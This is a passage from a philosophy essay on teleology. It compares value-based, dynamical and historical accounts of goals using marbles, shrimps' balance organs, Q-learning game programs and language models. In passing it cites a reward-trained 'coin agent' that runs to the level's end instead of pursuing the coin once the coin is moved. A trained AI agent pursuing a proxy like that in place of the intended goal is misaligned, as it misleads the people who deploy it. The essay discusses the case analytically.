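A more common worry is that value isn't a natural fact, so an account based on it would leave nature without goals. Bedau replies that he only links goals to value, so people can hold that goals are real or that observers project them onto the world, depending on which they believe about value. He also distinguishes goodness from moral value. Water makes a plant healthier, and a botanist can establish this by studying the plant, even though it is neither just nor fair that the plant gets water. Finally, he argues that philosophers no longer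 agree on how facts differ from values, so nobody can use the distinction to refute him.

If we give the reply about projection, we accept the last of the four classic objections, that the observer decides what has a goal. The botanist is a better answer, but it leads us to define a plant's good by its states, for example as whatever keeps it alive and growing, and a similar definition would give the whirlpool a good too. Bedau says that explaining why plants have interests and solar systems don't would require a theory of value, which he doesn't offer in the paper, so we can't yet write his condition as a clause of Flint's definition.

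### The animal around the marble

Flint has a strong reply to the example of the two marbles because he examines whole systems. The marble and bowl may behave identically in both cases, but an animal with a balance organ does not behave like a bowl on a table.

Suppose an animal leans at a small angle θ, measured in radians, and would topple faster the further it leaned. It pushes back in proportion to the marble's distance x from the middle of the organ:

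θ′ = θ − kx,

with time in seconds. If the organ is round with a radius of 5 millimetres, the marble settles at x = 5θ. With k = 0.4 the equation becomes θ′ = −θ, so a lean of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, halves every 0.7 seconds. With k = 0 the lean doubles every 0.7 seconds until the animal falls over. The marble follows the same rule, x = 5θ, in both cases.

An observer can detect the difference by gluing the marble in place. An animal that relies on the marble will fall, while one that balances by eyesight and merely carries a marble in a hollow will stay up. The test is harder to apply to the person checking a surface, who may look at the marble and do nothing, in which case gluing it would change only what the person believes.

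Bedau anticipates this reply. He grants that the animal and the person probably meet complex conditions that a plain marble does not, since a beneficiary has to contain the marble or use it. But he denies that those conditions give the marble its purpose. A solar system with many planets, moons and comets could contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would be goal-directed.

The solar system example shows that belonging to a large, complicated system isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the dynamics of the animal and the solar system are alike in the relevant way. If someone glued down a marble in a bowl on one of the moons, every planet would continue in its orbit, because nothing in the solar system makes corrections that depend on the marble. To block Flint's reply, Bedau needs an example of a larger system that uses the marble as the animal does but benefits nobody.

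Suppose that on a lifeless planet, a freak accident has assembled a legged machine that obeys the same equation as the animal. When it leans, its marble shifts and it rights itself. Nobody built it or benefits from it, so on Bedau's account it has no goal. I find that much harder to accept than the claim that a marble in a bowl has no goal, and people who call thermostats goal-directed probably will too. Bedau may still be right, but the solar system example doesn't show that he is.

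Tugby's view of functions helps explain why the pair of marbles seemed so persuasive. In *Teleology* he defends the theory that a thing has a function when it contributes to a goal of some system. On this theory, the two marbles show only that a part's function depends on the system it belongs to. The system's dynamics could still determine whether the system itself has a goal.

### Behaviour that occurs because of its results

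The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a different repair in the 1970s, which refers to history instead of value. He was developing an idea of Charles Taylor's, who is not the Richard Taylor who criticised the 1943 paper. In the version given by Koons (1998), behaviour B occurs for the sake of a goal G when two conditions hold:

- B tends to bring about G.
- B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G.

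A plain marble meets the first condition, since rolling tends to bring it to the bottom. But it fails the second, because the slope makes it roll. If a ridge of clay always stopped it halfway, it would still roll as far as the ridge. The balance organ meets both conditions if animals have it because it kept their ancestors upright. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* defends a similar conclusion about some operant behaviour, which is behaviour shaped by its consequences, such as a rat pressing a lever because pressing has brought it food.

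However, Wright's formula also fits some systems that don't seem to have a purpose. Godfrey-Smith adapts an example from Christopher Boorse in which a small rock props up a larger one in a fast stream. The small rock stays there because holding up the larger one keeps the water from carrying it away, but nobody would say that propping up rocks is its purpose. Boorse also imagined a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. These cases bring back the equilibrium problem, since the rock and the leak merely persist.

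The usual remedy is to require a process that selects among alternatives. The philosopher Nicholas Shea counts natural selection and learning from feedback as such processes. The rock and the leak involve neither, but natural selection could have produced the balance organ.

This remedy separates Wright's approach from Bedau's. Suppose chance assembled an exact copy of the animal, including its organ. The copy benefits from good balance as much as the original does, but no ancestor's survival explains why it has the organ. On the selection account, the copy's organ has no function until it acquires a history of selection.

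Wright's first condition also runs into the problem of goals that nothing can reach. The program that looks for a fraction whose square is 2 doesn't tend to find one.

### Two programs that play alike

Trained systems make good test cases for the historical repair because researchers can know their whole history. Patrick Butlin uses them this way in "Machine Learning, Functions and Goals", in the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy* (2022). He argues that reinforcement learning can give a system goals but that supervised learning, in which a program adjusts itself to match correct answers, can't.

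His main example of reinforcement learning is a program that learned to play Atari video games from the score. It keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward to which each action will lead. After action a in situation s, it moves its estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ discounts later rewards.

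Suppose a program playing a game can take a token worth 1 point, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a prize worth 10. Let γ be 0.9, and let the program correct each error in full. After taking the prize once, it values that move at 10. The next time it opens the door, it raises its estimate for opening it to 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the token's 1. From then on it opens the door *because* the door leads to the prize.

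Suppose we train a second program by supervised learning on a list that pairs each situation with the first program's action. It plays identically, but nothing in its training depended on where the door led. Butlin holds that only the first program has a goal. Like the two marbles, the two programs behave the same way, but they differ in history rather than value. The larger system doesn't distinguish them either, since both play the same game.

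While the programs are still learning, an experimenter can tell them apart by removing the prize. The first program goes through the door twice more, learning on the first trip that the prize is gone and lowering its estimate for the door to 0 on the second. It then takes the token instead. The second program keeps opening the door for as long as its list specifies that move. But engineers sometimes switch off learning once a program plays well enough, and then neither program adapts. Butlin argues that the first program still has its goal, because its history explains its actions.

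This makes no difference to someone who wants to know what the two frozen programs will do, and Flint's definition classifies both programs the same way. He could account for the history only by extending the system to include the training, and the verdict would then describe the training process more than the program it produced.

Supporters of the historical approach disagree about how far it extends. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the function of a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is whatever they do to reduce the model's measured error. This account distinguishes normal from abnormal pursuit of a goal. Butlin would agree that the weights have a function but deny that the model has a goal, because in basic training it predicts the next word of existing text and its outputs don't affect what it sees next. Reinforcement learning over whole conversations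 could meet his conditions for having a goal.

Even if the model has a function, it may not be the one its users expect. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) observes that it is hard to find a function in basic training that involves the world as well as text. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that further training may supply one by pushing the model to make its outputs match the facts. Suppose a text lists popular myths as if they were true, and a model with only basic training continues it with the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If the model's function is to predict text, it is working properly in doing so.

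On Bedau's account, the answer depends on whose good is at stake. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) leaves open whether an AI system's purpose comes from its designers' intentions, from some equivalent of survival for the system, or from the combination of people and AI. Designers and users have interests, but whether a language model does is disputed. If the users want true statements, the sentence about the Great Wall is a failure. So the two repairs can give different answers about whether a system is working as it should.

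Both repairs may imply that the coin was the goal of the agent that ran past it. Running right persisted through training because it led to the coin, which the researchers rewarded. However, the agent doesn't go to the coin when someone moves it.

### Settling in the wrong state

Bedau objected that a behavioural definition assigns the wrong goal to a defective system, as it assigns the goal of 31°C to the room with the jammed thermostat. In 1893 the physiologist Alois Kreidl produced a similar defect in the balance organs of shrimps. Shrimps replace the grains in these organs when they moult, and he gave them only iron filings. When he held a magnet above them, they turned upside down.

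As long as the magnet stays in place, a shrimp in this state is an optimizing system whose target is being upside down. But nobody would say its balance organ is for that. Taken literally, Wright's formula has trouble here too, because the iron grains no longer tend to keep the shrimp upright. Later versions avoid the problem by basing an organ's function on what earlier organs of the same type did, so the organ keeps its function even when it can't perform it.

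Bedau's objection is decisive if we want to analyse the word "purpose". In *Teleology*, Tugby requires any adequate theory of function to distinguish a malfunction from the absence of a function. A stopped heart is malfunctioning, but a stone that doesn't pump blood is not, because pumping blood isn't its function. We can't make this distinction with Flint's definition, because it describes only where a system goes.

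But someone who has to deal with a system may want exactly that description. Predicting which way up the shrimp will be in an hour requires knowing about the magnet and the filings, since a prediction based on the organ's function would be wrong. Similarly, a person deciding whether to use the coin agent on new levels needs to know that it will run to the right-hand end. Saying that its goal is the coin is reasonable as a description of its history, but it doesn't predict this behavior.

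Knowing the function does help with prediction when somebody will step in. If the people in the overheated house call a repairer, the house and its occupants together return to 20°C. This suggests that, in Flint's terms, a part malfunctions when it is in a state that a larger system tends to correct. But by this definition, the thermostat would stop malfunctioning if everyone moved out, and healthy dandelions would be malfunctioning if a gardener tended to pull them up. The dynamics of the larger system are therefore not enough to distinguish working from broken.

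### Whether goals reduce to something else

Philosophers still disagree about what that something is and whether we can describe it without mentioning goals. Tugby thinks we can't, so he turns to irreducible powers. His *Teleology* leaves open whether functions involve value.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, accept that the world is physical and treat it as deterministic, but they don't think teleology has to reduce to mechanism. They argue that goal-directedness requires the possibility of failure. Squirrels eat most acorns, and if every acorn became an oak, there would be little point in saying that acorns aim at anything. Babcock and McShea hold that failure is possible even in a deterministic world and in purely physical systems.

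Flint's definition allows for this type of failure, because an eaten acorn has left the basin of attraction. But the upside-down shrimp has reached the wrong target, and the edge of a basin doesn't explain what makes that target wrong.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain purpose by how an organism works now, so their account doesn't rely on its ancestry or a separate theory of value. On their view, the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the other organs depend on its doing so, and the heart depends on them. They describe goals as temporary attractors, similar to Flint's target sets, but they add conditions. The organism must begin an action in relation to a goal, adjust when something interferes, and end the action appropriately, by recognising success and moving on, by persisting, or by giving up in a way that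 makes sense. A cat meets the last condition when it leaves the mouse hole after catching the mouse, but a marble that has merely come to rest does not.

On this account, errors are breakdowns in the coordination between an organism's activities and goals. An upside-down shrimp could be in error because its position interferes with other things it has to do. The frozen game-playing programs don't keep themselves going by playing, so this account gives no standard by which either could make a mistake. Any standard for them would have to come from their training or from the people who use them.
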